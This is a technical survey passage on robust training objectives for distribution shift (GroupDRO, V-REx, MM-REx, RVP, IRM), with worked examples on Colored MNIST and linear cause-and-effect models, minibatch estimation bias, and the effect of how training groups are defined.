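MM-REx allows any weights that add up to one and do not fall below a limit λ_min. When the limit is 0, this is GroupDRO. When it is negative, the maximum is still easy to find. Give every environment the least weight allowed, which leaves 1 − mλ_min, and give all of that to the environment with the highest risk. The result is

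(1 − mλ_min) · max_e R_e + λ_min Σ R_e.

With four environments and λ_min = −0.25, the environment with the highest risk gets a weight of 1.75 and the other three get −0.25 each. For the example risks, the weighted sum is 2 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.9, which is higher than any of the four risks.

With ε = 1 − mλ_min, the formula becomes R̄ + ε (max_e R_e − R̄). ERM corresponds to ε = 0 and GroupDRO to ε = 1. The example has ε = 2, so the MM-REx objective exceeds the maximum by as much as the maximum exceeds the mean. Values between 0 and 1 are also useful. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a more general formula, in which each weight must lie between (1 − ε)/m and (1 − ε)/m + ε/(αm). The worst case is then (1 − ε) times the mean plus ε times CVaR, and CVaR equals the maximum when α = 1/m. A positive lower limit guarantees every environment some influence,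 while a negative one allows training to increase the risk in easier environments to improve the objective.

As λ_min goes to minus infinity, ε grows without limit, and so does the objective unless all the risks are equal. The same happens to the V-REx objective as λ grows, so both methods enforce equal risks in the limit.

With two environments, MM-REx and RVP are the same objective, because the maximum risk is then exactly one standard deviation above the mean. Both penalise |R_1 − R_2|, which Williamson and Menon (2019) had already proposed as a measure of unfairness between groups. In fairness work, equal risk is the goal, whereas Krueger and colleagues use it to improve performance in new environments.

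Xie and colleagues go too far in calling the two methods equivalent for any number of environments. They show that for a given predictor some κ makes the two values agree, but this κ depends on the predictor's risks. Take one predictor with risks 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another with risks 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. Both have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.173, so RVP and V-REx each score them equally, whatever the coefficient. MM-REx with λ_min = −0.25 gives the first 0.6 and the second 1.0, because it puts extra weight on the largest risk, while variance treats an unusually easy environment the same as an unusually hard one.

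### Variance instead of standard deviation

V-REx itself does not appear in the table of weight sets, and no set of weights would put it there. Doubling all the risks doubles the maximum of their weighted sums, whatever the set, but it quadruples their variance. V-REx can still be written as a worst case if moving away from equal weights has a price instead of a limit:

R̄ + λs² = max over q of [Σ q_e R_e − D(q)/(4λ)],

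where the weights may have any sign and add up to one. The best weights are exactly the gradient weights w_e derived above. At λ = 5 they are −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1. Their weighted sum of risks is 0.65, their divergence is 3.5, and the price is 3.5/20 = 0.175. That leaves 0.475, the V-REx score.

Kuhn and colleagues use the same relation in the other direction, writing √r · s as the minimum over λ of λs² + r/(4λ). They remark that the literature loosely calls the standard-deviation term a "variance regularizer", but the difference between standard deviation and variance matters for training.

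At any point in training, V-REx has the same gradient weights as RVP with κ = 2λs. For the four example risks, λ = 5 corresponds to κ = 1.87. If training then shrinks every deviation from the mean to a tenth of its size, the RVP weights do not change, because they depend only on the ratios (R_e − R̄)/s. The V-REx weights move most of the way back to equality, to 0.2, 0.225, 0.25 and 0.325. The variance penalty weakens as the risks converge, while the standard-deviation penalty keeps its full strength until they are equal.

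In the earlier example, the risks of groups A and B are θ² and (1 − θ)² + 0.2, which are equal at θ = 0.6. RVP has its minimum exactly at θ = 0.6 for any κ of at least 0.2. The V-REx minimum only approaches 0.6 as λ grows, and is at θ = 0.583 when λ = 5.

This exactness comes with a kink in the RVP objective where the risks are equal. At that point s is zero and the RVP weights are undefined. With two environments, the weights swap abruptly as one risk overtakes the other. The same happens in MM-REx, where with λ_min = −0.25 the weights jump from −0.25 and 1.25 to 1.25 and −0.25. The V-REx weights pass smoothly through 0.5 and 0.5. Krueger and colleagues suspect that this is why V-REx did somewhat better than MM-REx on Colored MNIST, with 68.7% accuracy in the test environment against 66.1%. The reported standard errors or deviations, 0.9 and 1.5 points, are large enough to make this gap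 inconclusive.

Squaring also makes λ depend on the scale of the loss. In the Colored MNIST table of the first section, the colour predictor has a mean risk 0.10 lower than the shape predictor's and a standard deviation of 0.05. RVP selects the shape predictor once κ exceeds 2, but V-REx does so only once λ exceeds 40, because 0.05 squared is only 0.0025. Doubling the loss would leave the threshold for κ at 2 but lower the threshold for λ to 20. A value of λ that works for one loss function or dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

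### Negative weights and negative probabilities

Mixing environments with nonnegative weights always gives a possible environment, but combining them with negative weights may not. In Colored MNIST, weighting the training environments by 8 and −7 gives the test environment, but weights of 10 and −9 would require the colour code to disagree with the label 110% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two binary inputs that are independent of each other. In the four training environments, the first input equals 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9, in all four combinations. Let λ_min be −0.5, so that the most extreme weights are 2.5 on one environment and −0.5 on each of the others. If the environment with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 has the weight of 2.5, the mixture assigns these "probabilities" to the four possible inputs:

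| | Second input 0 | Second input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input 0 | −0.38 | 0.58 |
| First input 1 | −0.32 | 1.12 |

The entries sum to 1, but two are negative and one exceeds 1. Krueger and colleagues call this a *quasiprobability distribution*. The first input's probability of being 1 moves from 0.6 to 0.8, which is a plausible extrapolation. The second input's probability already varies from 0.1 to 0.9 in training, and the same weights push it to 1.7.

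For an impossible mixture of this kind, the objective does not describe performance in any environment that could occur. A loss on an input with negative probability lowers the objective. The method can still be useful, because a predictor with equal risks in all the training environments has the same weighted sum under any weights, possible or not. But λ_min, or λ in V-REx, is hard to interpret as the size of the expected change. The same limit also applies in every direction, although the data may allow extrapolation in some directions but not others.

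### What small batches do to the penalty

The formulas so far use the true risks, but in practice each training step estimates them from a small batch of examples. For ERM this adds noise but no bias, since the average loss in a random batch equals the true risk in expectation. The variance of the estimated risks, however, is a biased estimate of the variance of the true risks.

Take two environments, with n examples from each in the batch, and let v be the variance of the loss from one example to the next within an environment. The variance of two risks is (R_1 − R_2)²/4. Each estimated risk has a sampling variance of v/n, so the estimated difference has a sampling variance of 2v/n. The expected square of the estimated difference is the true square plus 2v/n, and dividing by four gives

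expected penalty = λ [(R_1 − R_2)²/4 + v/(2n)].

The estimated variance is therefore too high by v/(2n) on average, even when the true risks are equal. With m environments the excess is (1 − 1/m)v/n.

A constant excess would do no harm, but v depends on the predictor. Consider the colour and shape predictors again, with a loss of 1 for an error. A predictor with error rate p has a loss variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 for shape in both environments and 0.16 and 0.09 for colour. With 50 examples from each environment per batch, the expected values are:

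| Predictor | True variance of the risks | Excess from sampling | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 |
| Shape alone | 0 | 0.001875 | 0.001875 |

The difference in variance that V-REx depends on shrinks from 0.0025 to 0.001875, and the λ needed to prefer shape rises from 40 to about 53. With 12 or fewer examples from each environment, the estimated variance is on average higher for the shape predictor than for the colour predictor, so no value of λ makes V-REx prefer shape. Minibatch V-REx therefore penalises the spread of losses within each environment as well as differences in risk between environments.

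One remedy is to estimate v from the same batch and subtract the excess. Another is to split the batch in two and multiply the difference in risk measured on one half by the difference measured on the other. The sampling errors of the two halves are independent, so the product is unbiased. Either estimate can be negative in a given batch. Larger batches also help, since the excess is proportional to 1/n.

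An estimated maximum has an upward bias too. If two environments have the same true risk, chance will make one look worse in nearly every batch, and the maximum will be that higher estimate. With roughly normal sampling errors, it exceeds the true risk by √(v/(πn)) on average. For the shape predictor and n = 50 this is 0.035, so its apparent worst-case risk is 0.285 instead of 0.25. For the colour predictor the excess is only about 0.0025, because its two risks are far enough apart that the environment with the lower true risk seldom has the higher estimate. The bias is largest for predictors with equal risks, and it falls as 1/√n, so quadrupling the batch only halves it. With two environments, RVP's bias is κ times as large, because its penalty is κ times the distance from the mean to the maximum.

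The GroupDRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues largely avoids this bias because its weights depend on the losses from many steps, not on the maximum of a single batch. The same approach would work for V-REx. Computing the weights w_e from running averages of the risks, instead of from the current batch, removes most of the link between a batch's sampling error and the weight on its gradient. The averages lag behind the model, so they must be short enough to follow the risks as they change.

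## Do the two objectives select the same predictor?

GroupDRO and V-REx select the same predictor when the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk has the same risk in every training environment. Otherwise, they select different predictors once λ is large enough.

An *equal-risk predictor* has the same risk in every training environment, and the minimal one has the lowest such risk. Krueger and colleagues define the aim of risk extrapolation as finding this predictor. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, call it the minimal invariant-risk predictor. Let r be its risk. Its variance is zero, so its V-REx score is r for every λ. The V-REx solution has the lowest score of all, so

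R̄ + λ · (variance of the risks) ≤ r.

Because losses are not negative, the variance of the risks is at most r/λ, which shrinks to zero as λ grows. The mean risk never exceeds r. If the risks change continuously with the parameters and the parameters stay bounded, the V-REx solutions therefore approach, as λ grows, a predictor with the lowest risk among those that have equal risk in every environment.

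Suppose some GroupDRO solution has equal risks. The maximum risk of any other equal-risk predictor is its common risk, and no predictor has a lower maximum than GroupDRO's. The GroupDRO solution is therefore a minimal equal-risk predictor, which is what V-REx selects when λ is large. (If GroupDRO has several solutions, it may return one whose other risks are lower.) If no GroupDRO solution has equal risks, the minimal equal-risk predictor has a strictly higher maximum risk, so V-REx with a large λ equalizes the training risks but has a higher worst-case training risk than GroupDRO.

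We can recognise the second case by training a model on the hardest environment alone and comparing its risks across environments. If its risk is still highest there, the model has unequal risks and is already a GroupDRO solution, because no model does better in that environment. Neither group passes this test in the earlier example with groups A and B. A model trained on B alone has a risk of 0.2 on B and 1 on A, and one trained on A alone does worse on B than on A, so GroupDRO had to balance the two.

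An example from Krueger and colleagues shows that the two objectives can select the same predictor or different ones. In a simplified version, a model has no features and predicts label 1 with probability p, while the share of label 1 varies between environments. If the shares are 60% and 80%, GroupDRO selects p = 1, with error rates of 40% and 20%. V-REx, in the limit of a large variance penalty, selects p = 0.5, because no other value gives equal errors. If the shares are 30% and 80%, GroupDRO also selects p = 0.5. The objectives agree in this example when the share of label 1 is below 50% in one training environment and above 50% in another.

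### One cause and one effect

The following example has two features, one a cause of the label and the other an effect. It adapts a model from Arjovsky and colleagues:

- X₁ has variance 1.
- Y = X₁ + noise of variance 1.
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance s.

All the noise terms are independent and have mean zero. In the two training environments s is 1 and 3, and nothing else changes. The prediction is aX₁ + bX₂ and the loss is the squared error. Substituting the equations into Y − aX₁ − bX₂ gives the risk

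R_s = (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + s b².

The first term is the same in both environments, so it raises the mean and the maximum but does not change the variance. Every solution therefore has a = 1 − b, which leaves only b to choose. The *causal predictor*, which uses X₁ alone, has b = 0.

ERM minimises the average risk, (1 − b)² + 2b², which gives b = 1/3. The environment with s = 3 is always the harder one, so GroupDRO minimises its risk, (1 − b)² + 3b², which gives b = 1/4. The two risks differ by 2b², so their variance is b⁴, and V-REx minimises (1 − b)² + 2b² + λb⁴. Setting the derivative to zero gives 3b + 2λb³ = 1. The table lists each solution, the weights it puts on the two training environments, and its risks in those environments and in two noisier ones.

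| Objective | b | Weights | Risk, s = 1 | Risk, s = 3 | Risk, s = 9 | Risk, s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1/3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.44 | 11.6 |
| GroupDRO, and V-REx at λ = 8 | 1/4 | 0, 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 6.8 |
| V-REx at λ = 350 | 0.1 | −3, 4 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| V-REx in the limit | 0 | no finite weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

V-REx thus selects the GroupDRO solution at λ = 8 and moves past it as λ increases. The GroupDRO solution has a lower risk than the causal predictor until s exceeds 7, more than twice the largest value in training. Beyond that, its risk grows without limit as s increases. Which predictor is better depends on how noisy X₂ can become, which the training data do not determine.

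The risk is linear in s, so weighting the training risks at s = 1 and s = 3 by −3 and 4 gives the risk at s = −3 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 9. V-REx at λ = 350 therefore selects the best linear predictor for an environment with three times the largest noise variance in training. To select the best linear predictor for noise variance S, V-REx needs λ = (S − 2)(S + 1)²/2, which is 8 for S = 3, 350 for S = 9 and about 500,000 for S = 100.

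The required λ rises so steeply because b⁴ is almost flat near zero. RVP, which penalises the standard deviation, has the solution b = 1/(3 + κ), so it reaches 0.1 at κ = 7, but it doesn't reach b = 0 for any finite κ either. In the example with groups A and B, RVP did make the risks equal at a finite κ, because a small change in the parameter there produces a proportional change in the difference between the risks. Here the difference is 2b², which near zero is too small to outweigh the benefit of using X₂.

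Eastwood and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure, drawing the noise in X₂ at random for 1,000 environments of 200,000 examples each. Their method, *quantile risk minimization*, estimates how a predictor's risk is distributed across environments and minimises a chosen quantile of that distribution. If the estimated distribution is normal, this quantile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as in RVP. As the quantile approached 100%, the coefficients approached those of the causal predictor.

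In a second version of the example, s is 1 in both environments, and the variance of X₁ is 1 in one and 3 in the other. That variance multiplies only the term (1 − a − b)², which is zero at the minimum of all three objectives. ERM, GroupDRO and V-REx therefore all select a = b = 1/2, for every λ, with a risk of 0.5 in both environments. This is a minimal equal-risk predictor, but it relies on the effect as much as on the cause. If s rises to 100 at test time, the predictor's risk rises to 25.25.

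### Can a weighted average find the invariance?

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that worst-group training cannot find an invariant predictor. They state in Proposition 2 that, under the usual differentiability conditions, the GroupDRO solution is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of some weighted sum of the training risks with nonnegative weights. Subtracting a fixed baseline from each environment's risk beforehand does not change this. They conclude that robust learning, like ERM, "would never discover the desired invariance".

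The argument holds in the linear example. Nonnegative weights that add up to one give a noise variance s between 1 and 3, and the best b is 1/(1 + s), so b stays between 1/4 and 1/2. V-REx can select a b outside this range because its weights can be negative, but no finite weights give the causal predictor, a = 1 and b = 0. At that point the slope of the risk in b is −2 in every environment, so it is also −2 under any weights that add up to one. V-REx only approaches b = 0 as its weights grow without limit, and b = 0.01 requires weights of −48 and 49.

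"Never" is too strong as a general claim, because the proposition rules out the invariant predictor only if no ordinary mixture of the training environments favours it. If we add a third environment to the example, where X₂ is set to a nonzero constant c, the risk there is (1 − a)² + 1 + b²c². Only the causal predictor reaches the minimum of 1. It also has a risk of 1 in the other two environments, so GroupDRO selects it, as does V-REx in the limit. GroupDRO does not select the invariant predictor in the original example because X₂ is helpful in both training environments. Adding a single environment where X₂ is useless or misleading can be enough to change the result.

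### When do equal risks identify the causes?

Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems about when equal risks lead to the causal predictor. Both assume that the data include all the causes of Y, that the environments differ by interventions on the features, and that Y is equally hard to predict from its causes in every environment.

The first theorem covers linear models with squared loss. If, for every feature, there are three environments in which an experimenter has fixed that feature at three different values, then the minimal equal-risk predictor has the causal coefficients. To see why, suppose that a predictor has the wrong coefficient on some feature, and take the last such feature in causal order. If the experimenter fixes it at x, the risk is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic takes any value at most twice, so the risks cannot be equal at three values of x. In the linear example,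 fixing X₂ at 1 and at −1 adds b² to the risk both times, so those two environments alone do not rule out a nonzero b, but adding a third with X₂ = 0 does.

This theorem covers cases in which GroupDRO fails. Suppose Y has two effects, X₂ and X₃, each equal to Y plus noise of variance 1, and each of the three features is fixed in turn at −1, 0 and 1. The predictor ⅔X₁ + ⅓X₂ + ⅓X₃ has a risk of at most 0.67 in all nine environments, while the causal predictor has a risk of 1. The mixed predictor has the lower risk because whenever one effect carries no information, the other still does. GroupDRO therefore does not select the causal predictor, but V-REx does in the limit. If both effects are fixed at 3 at test time, the mixed predictor has a risk of 5.1, while the causal predictor has a risk of 1.

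The second theorem drops linearity but assumes equal risks under every possible intervention on the features and a loss that only the true probabilities minimise. A predictor that meets the equal-risk criterion must then match the true mechanism for Y at every input. Krueger and colleagues present the theorem only as an insight, since it needs infinitely many environments. It also does not show that V-REx and GroupDRO select different predictors. The proof shows that the causal mechanism has the same risk in every environment and that any other predictor has a higher risk in at least one. The causal mechanism therefore also has the lowest maximum risk, so worst-group training would find it too if the training data included every intervention.

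Eastwood and colleagues replace the specific interventions with a more general condition. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. Y is a linear function of the observed features plus noise.
2. The predictors are linear.
3. The loss is the squared error.
4. The causal predictor has the same risk in every environment.
5. A system of equations, built from the covariances of the features and the noise, has only one solution.

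The causal predictor is then the only minimal equal-risk predictor. The fourth assumption fails if label noise varies between environments. The fifth nearly restates the conclusion, since it requires that no other linear predictor has risks that are equal across the training environments and as low as the causal predictor's. The theorem adds a way to check this for a given set of interventions. With s = 1 and s = 3, the fifth assumption holds because equal risks force b = 0. If only the variance of X₁ changes, it fails because the predictor with a = b = 1/2 has a risk of 0.5 in every training environment, below the causal predictor's 1.

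### How many environments does this take?

Three interventions per feature is hard to achieve for images, which have hundreds of relevant features that nobody can set one by one. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that a shortage of environments is a real obstacle, not just a gap in the proofs. In their model, each label produces some features whose distribution is the same in every environment and others whose average strength depends on the environment. The learner has unlimited data and sees a linear transformation of all the features.

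They prove that if there are no more environments than changing features, a predictor that uses the changing features can achieve a lower V-REx objective than the best invariant predictor, for every λ. The result requires the changing features to have linearly independent averages and the same noise variance in every environment. For example, suppose two changing features have average strengths of 3 and 1 in one environment, and 1 and 3 in the other. Their sum has an average strength of 4 in both. A predictor that uses this sum along with the invariant features has the same risk in both environments, and that risk is lower than with the invariant features alone.

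GroupDRO selects the same predictor here. Swapping the two spurious features swaps the environments, so with a convex loss there is a GroupDRO solution that weights the two features equally and has equal risk in both environments. ERM also selects this predictor, which fails if the relation between both features and the label reverses.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the changing features on inputs near the training data and uses them everywhere else. It differs from the invariant predictor on at most a fraction p of the training data, and p shrinks exponentially with the number of changing features. If the risks are error rates, their variance is at most p²/4, so the penalty has almost no effect. In environments far enough from the training data, this predictor behaves like ERM. They conclude that such objectives offer no real improvement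 over ERM or worst-case training in this setting. The construction shows that a bad predictor with an excellent score exists, but not that gradient descent would find it, and networks trained on Colored MNIST do learn better predictors.

### Is extrapolation a sensible goal?

A second critique concerns the use of negative weights. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) point out that the worst case in MM-REx always comes from a finite list of weightings, one for each environment, as in GroupDRO. They find it unclear what such an objective means as a model of extrapolation.

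They instead propose a repeated game. In each round the learner picks a predictor, an adversary picks a test environment, and the learner sees the result and may retrain. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor chosen with hindsight. The training environments only determine which test environments the adversary may pick. Their losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount.

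If the adversary can play only ordinary mixtures, and no predictor is optimal for every mixture, regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as log T for any method. ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate. If the adversary can also use bounded negative weights, no method can guarantee that average regret per round goes to zero. If the adversary must fix its moves in advance, the guarantee becomes possible but is NP-hard to achieve, because a method that achieved it could approximate the largest set of unconnected points in a graph. The best possible regret is then of order √T, and ERM with a random perturbation achieves it, given a solver for nonconvex problems. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM, or its perturbed variant, is optimal for both tasks.

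These results bear less on the choice between GroupDRO and V-REx than that conclusion suggests. The learner in the game can retrain after each failure. In the linear example, ERM has a risk of 11.6 when it is first tested at s = 100. After retraining on all three environments with equal weight, its risk there is 1.02. Retraining gives ERM a good record over many rounds, but it doesn't help anyone who deploys a model only once. The proof that no method can guarantee vanishing regret also relies on a combination of risks that becomes negative, which allows the best predictor in hindsight to have a negative total loss. No real environment allows this with squared error. The hardness result does not depend on negative losses, and it is the stronger part of the critique.

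### Colored MNIST with trained networks

A model that can mix shape and colour gives a fuller picture than the two idealised predictors that represented the choice on Colored MNIST in the first section. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two numbers, X₁ for shape and X₂ for colour, each equal to 1 or −1 like the label, and uses half the squared error as the loss. The prediction is again aX₁ + bX₂. The ERM solution and the limit in the table below come from that paper, and the other two rows follow from the same formulas.

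| Objective | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| GroupDRO, and V-REx at λ ≈ 12 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| V-REx at λ ≈ 31 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| V-REx in the limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The pattern is the same as in the linear example. GroupDRO shifts only a little weight from colour to shape, and its predictor still follows colour whenever the two disagree. V-REx passes through that solution as λ increases, and gives shape the larger weight once λ exceeds about 31.

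Networks trained on the images behave much as this calculation predicts. Eastwood and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, either from random weights or after some initial training with ERM. They tried five penalty weights for each method that has one. The accuracies in the test environment, in percent, were:

| Method | From random weights | After ERM pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 | 27.9 |
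| GroupDRO | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| IRM | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| Quantile risk minimization | 53.4 | 71.4 |
| V-REx | 55.2 | 71.6 |

A network trained with ERM on greyscale digits, which cannot use colour, reached 72.1% accuracy. V-REx after pretraining was within the reported errors of that figure, while GroupDRO was barely distinguishable from ERM on the coloured digits. Krueger and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap, 68.7% for V-REx against 22.3% for GroupDRO, with settings tuned on the test environment. In their results, GroupDRO had the higher training accuracy, 88.9% against 71.5% for V-REx.

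The drop from 71.6% to 55.2% without pretraining shows that the result depends on where training starts as well as on the minimum of the objective. An untrained network does about equally badly in every environment, so its penalty is close to zero, and a strong penalty may keep it from learning anything that makes the risks differ. This probably explains why earlier work switched the penalty on only after a warm-up period. GroupDRO does not have this problem, but it has little to gain from a better starting point because its optimum relies on colour.

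Requiring equal risks can also work where the practical version of IRM fails. Kamath and colleagues change the flipping probabilities so that shape is wrong 10% of the time, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. IRM with a linear classifier keeps some weight on colour, and its test loss is 0.38 when colour is wrong 90% of the time. The minimal equal-risk predictor uses only shape and has a loss of 0.18 in every environment.

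### If one knows what can change

All the disagreements so far come from uncertainty about which environments are possible. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, ask what one can guarantee if this is known. Their method starts from a causal diagram that shows which variables influence others and marks the mechanisms that may differ between the training environments and the new one. The diagram and the training data together limit what the new environment can look like. The method then searches within those limits for the environment where a given predictor does worst.

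One of their examples shows that neither worst-group training nor equal risks need give the best result. Three classifiers have these error rates:

| Classifier uses | Training 1 | Training 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Of these three classifiers, GroupDRO selects the one that uses the unstable feature, because its highest training risk is 4%, compared with 5% for the one that uses the stable effect. As λ goes to infinity, V-REx selects the causal classifier, which has exactly equal risks across the training environments but makes five times as many errors in the new environment as the best of the three. For a middle range of λ, V-REx selects the classifier that uses the stable effect, which is the best of the three in the new environment.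 A penalty that tolerates small differences in risk can therefore do better than one that requires strict equality, and a predictor does not have to be causal to be robust.

To find the best classifier directly, Jalaldoust and colleagues alternate between two steps. They generate the environment allowed by the diagram in which the current classifier has the highest risk, then retrain the classifier to minimise its maximum risk over all the environments generated so far. The second step is worst-group training with the generated environments as groups. They prove that, with unlimited data, this procedure returns the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk that the data and the diagram permit.

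On Colored MNIST, the first generated environment had an almost perfect link between colour and label, so the classifier learned to use colour. The next environment reversed the link. Trained on both, the classifier used shape instead, and its worst-case error was about 0.25, the same as for a classifier trained on greyscale images. On the two original training environments, ordinary GroupDRO had a worst-case error of 0.90, ERM 0.95 and IRM 0.65. V-REx was not tested. The retraining step used the same objective as GroupDRO, and the environment with the reversed link made the difference. Jalaldoust and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven, since their method had a diagram showing that the colour mechanism could change and the others did not.

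## How much depends on how the groups are drawn?

Jalaldoust and colleagues had to generate an environment in which colour and label disagree, although the training data already contain such examples. Across the two training environments of Colored MNIST, 15% of the images have a colour that does not match their label. They are a minority in both environments, so a colour predictor's average performance in either one hides how badly it does on them.

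Sorting the same images by colour and label instead gives four groups: red with label 1, green with label 0, red with label 0, and green with label 1. A predictor that reads only the colour is always right in the first two groups, where colour and label match, and always wrong in the other two. A predictor that reads only the shape has an error rate of 0.25 in all four groups, because the label noise does not depend on the colour. The table compares this grouping with three others.

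| Images grouped by | Errors of colour | Errors of shape | GroupDRO selects | V-REx selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.25 | Colour | Shape if λ > 40 |
| Colour | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.25 | Colour | Colour |
| Colour and label | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 in all four | Shape | Shape |
| Shape and label | 0.15 in all four | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Colour | Colour |

The V-REx choices hold for every λ, including zero, except with the original environments. When the groups are drawn by colour and label, colour has a mean error of 0.5 over the four groups, which is enough to reject it without the variance penalty.

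A model that can mix the two features gives the same result. With the squared loss from the previous section, GroupDRO and V-REx (for every λ) both put a weight of 0.5 on shape and 0 on colour. On the original environments, GroupDRO gave colour the larger weight, and V-REx reached the weights of 0.5 and 0 only in the limit.

The regrouping works because it changes which test conditions are mixtures of the training groups. The test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, is a mixture of the four groups, with a weight of 0.45 on each mismatched group and 0.05 on each matched one. Building it from the original environments took weights of 8 and −7, which is not a mixture because one weight is negative.

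For either objective to reject a spurious feature, the groups must cross that feature with the label. If the groups follow colour alone, the colour predictor has a lower maximum risk than the shape predictor and zero variance in risk across groups, so neither objective rejects it. If the groups cross shape with the label, both objectives reject shape. The person who draws the groups therefore decides which feature counts as spurious. Group labels are more useful when the feature is hard to remove from the data. Colour can be removed by converting the images to greyscale, but the background of a photograph is much easier to label than to remove.

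### Why papers disagree about GroupDRO

Sagawa and colleagues form their groups this way, with one group for each pairing of a label and an attribute they expect to be spurious. In MultiNLI, one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "never" or "nobody". Crossing the three labels with the presence or absence of such words gives six groups. The smallest, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The test measures accuracy on the same six groups, so the worst test condition is always one of the training groups.

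Papers on unseen environments typically group the data by source. Their test environments can lie outside every mixture of those sources, as in Colored MNIST, and GroupDRO's guarantee does not cover such environments. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) similarly distinguishes GroupDRO, which builds its possible test distributions from predefined groups, from IRM and risk extrapolation, which rely on differences between environments. The favourable and unfavourable verdicts on GroupDRO are therefore each correct for the groups used in the papers that reach them.

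An equality penalty also depends on how the groups are drawn. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with photographs of cats and dogs, each with a background and a photographer's signature. In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. Irma signed 90% of the cat pictures in one environment, and Eric signed 90% of them in the other. Comparing the environments shows that the signature is spurious but not that the background is, because a classifier that relies on the background is wrong 10% of the time in both.

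Now suppose that a model relying on the animal itself is wrong 15% of the time. GroupDRO then selects the background over the animal, and so does V-REx for every λ. If each environment is split into its typical 90% and its untypical 10%, the background predictor has errors of 0, 1, 0 and 1 in the four groups, and both objectives select the animal. Zhao makes the general point that the theorem depends on how the data are collected, since the environments must vary the spurious factors while leaving the core mechanism unchanged.

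### How fine should the groups be?

Splitting groups more finely can expose hidden failures, but it also increases sampling error, which inflates the estimated maximum and variance just as it does in small batches. Suppose a predictor has a true error rate of 0.25 everywhere, and there are 4,800 training images. With four groups of 1,200, the highest error rate observed in any group is about 0.26 on average. With 480 groups of 10, it is about 0.70. If each example is its own group, a single wrong label can determine the maximum.

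### Which groups can one leave out?

For convex losses, the GroupDRO model is also the best model for some fixed worst mixture of the groups. If a group has zero weight in that mixture, removing it changes neither the mixture nor its best model, so the same model still solves the problem. In the cause-and-effect example, GroupDRO put all its weight on the environment with s = 3, and training without the environment with s = 1 gives the same b = 1/4. Removing that environment affects V-REx much more, because with only one environment left there is no variance to penalise, and V-REx can no longer move b towards zero.

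However, nobody knows these weights before solving the full problem, and an unlabelled group could have any weight. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, study this case without assuming convexity. Their proof shows that if removing a group does not lower the best achievable worst-group risk, every solution of the full problem also solves the reduced one. But the reduced problem may have other solutions that do badly on the omitted group.

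Their main proposition is that in every problem there is at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either ERM already solves the reduced GroupDRO problem, or some solution of the reduced problem has a higher risk on the omitted group than ERM has. The main case of the proof goes as follows:

1. Take a solution of the full GroupDRO problem whose group risks differ from those of ERM. It must be worse than ERM on some group, since otherwise it would have a lower average risk than ERM. Omit that group.
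2. If the best worst-group risk stays the same, the full solution still solves the reduced problem, and it is worse than ERM on the omitted group.
3. If the best worst-group risk falls, any reduced solution must do at least as badly on the omitted group as the full solution did. Otherwise it would have beaten the full solution on the full problem.

The proposition covers one suitably chosen group, on which full GroupDRO was already worse than ERM. It does not show how much leaving that group out adds to its risk. In the example with groups A and B, the increase is large. The risk on A is 0.25 with ERM, 0.36 with full GroupDRO, and 1 with GroupDRO when A is left out.

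Gourabathina and colleagues also simulated the problem with linear classifiers and two spurious features. In the known groups, one feature agrees with the label and the other opposes it. In the omitted group, these roles are reversed. Accuracy on the omitted group was 14 to 40 percentage points lower with GroupDRO than with ERM. This set-up is close to the worst possible, since the groups conflict directly and GroupDRO gave the omitted group's examples no weight, whereas ERM trained on them.

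On real data, incomplete groups did much less harm. In one test on CivilComments, the researchers revealed only one identity attribute, such as whether a comment mentions Muslims, and measured the worst accuracy over all identities. GroupDRO reached between 62.9% and 66.7%, depending on the attribute, compared with 48.0% for ERM. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, GroupDRO reached about 70% when the researchers revealed only race or only gender, compared with 41.7% for ERM.

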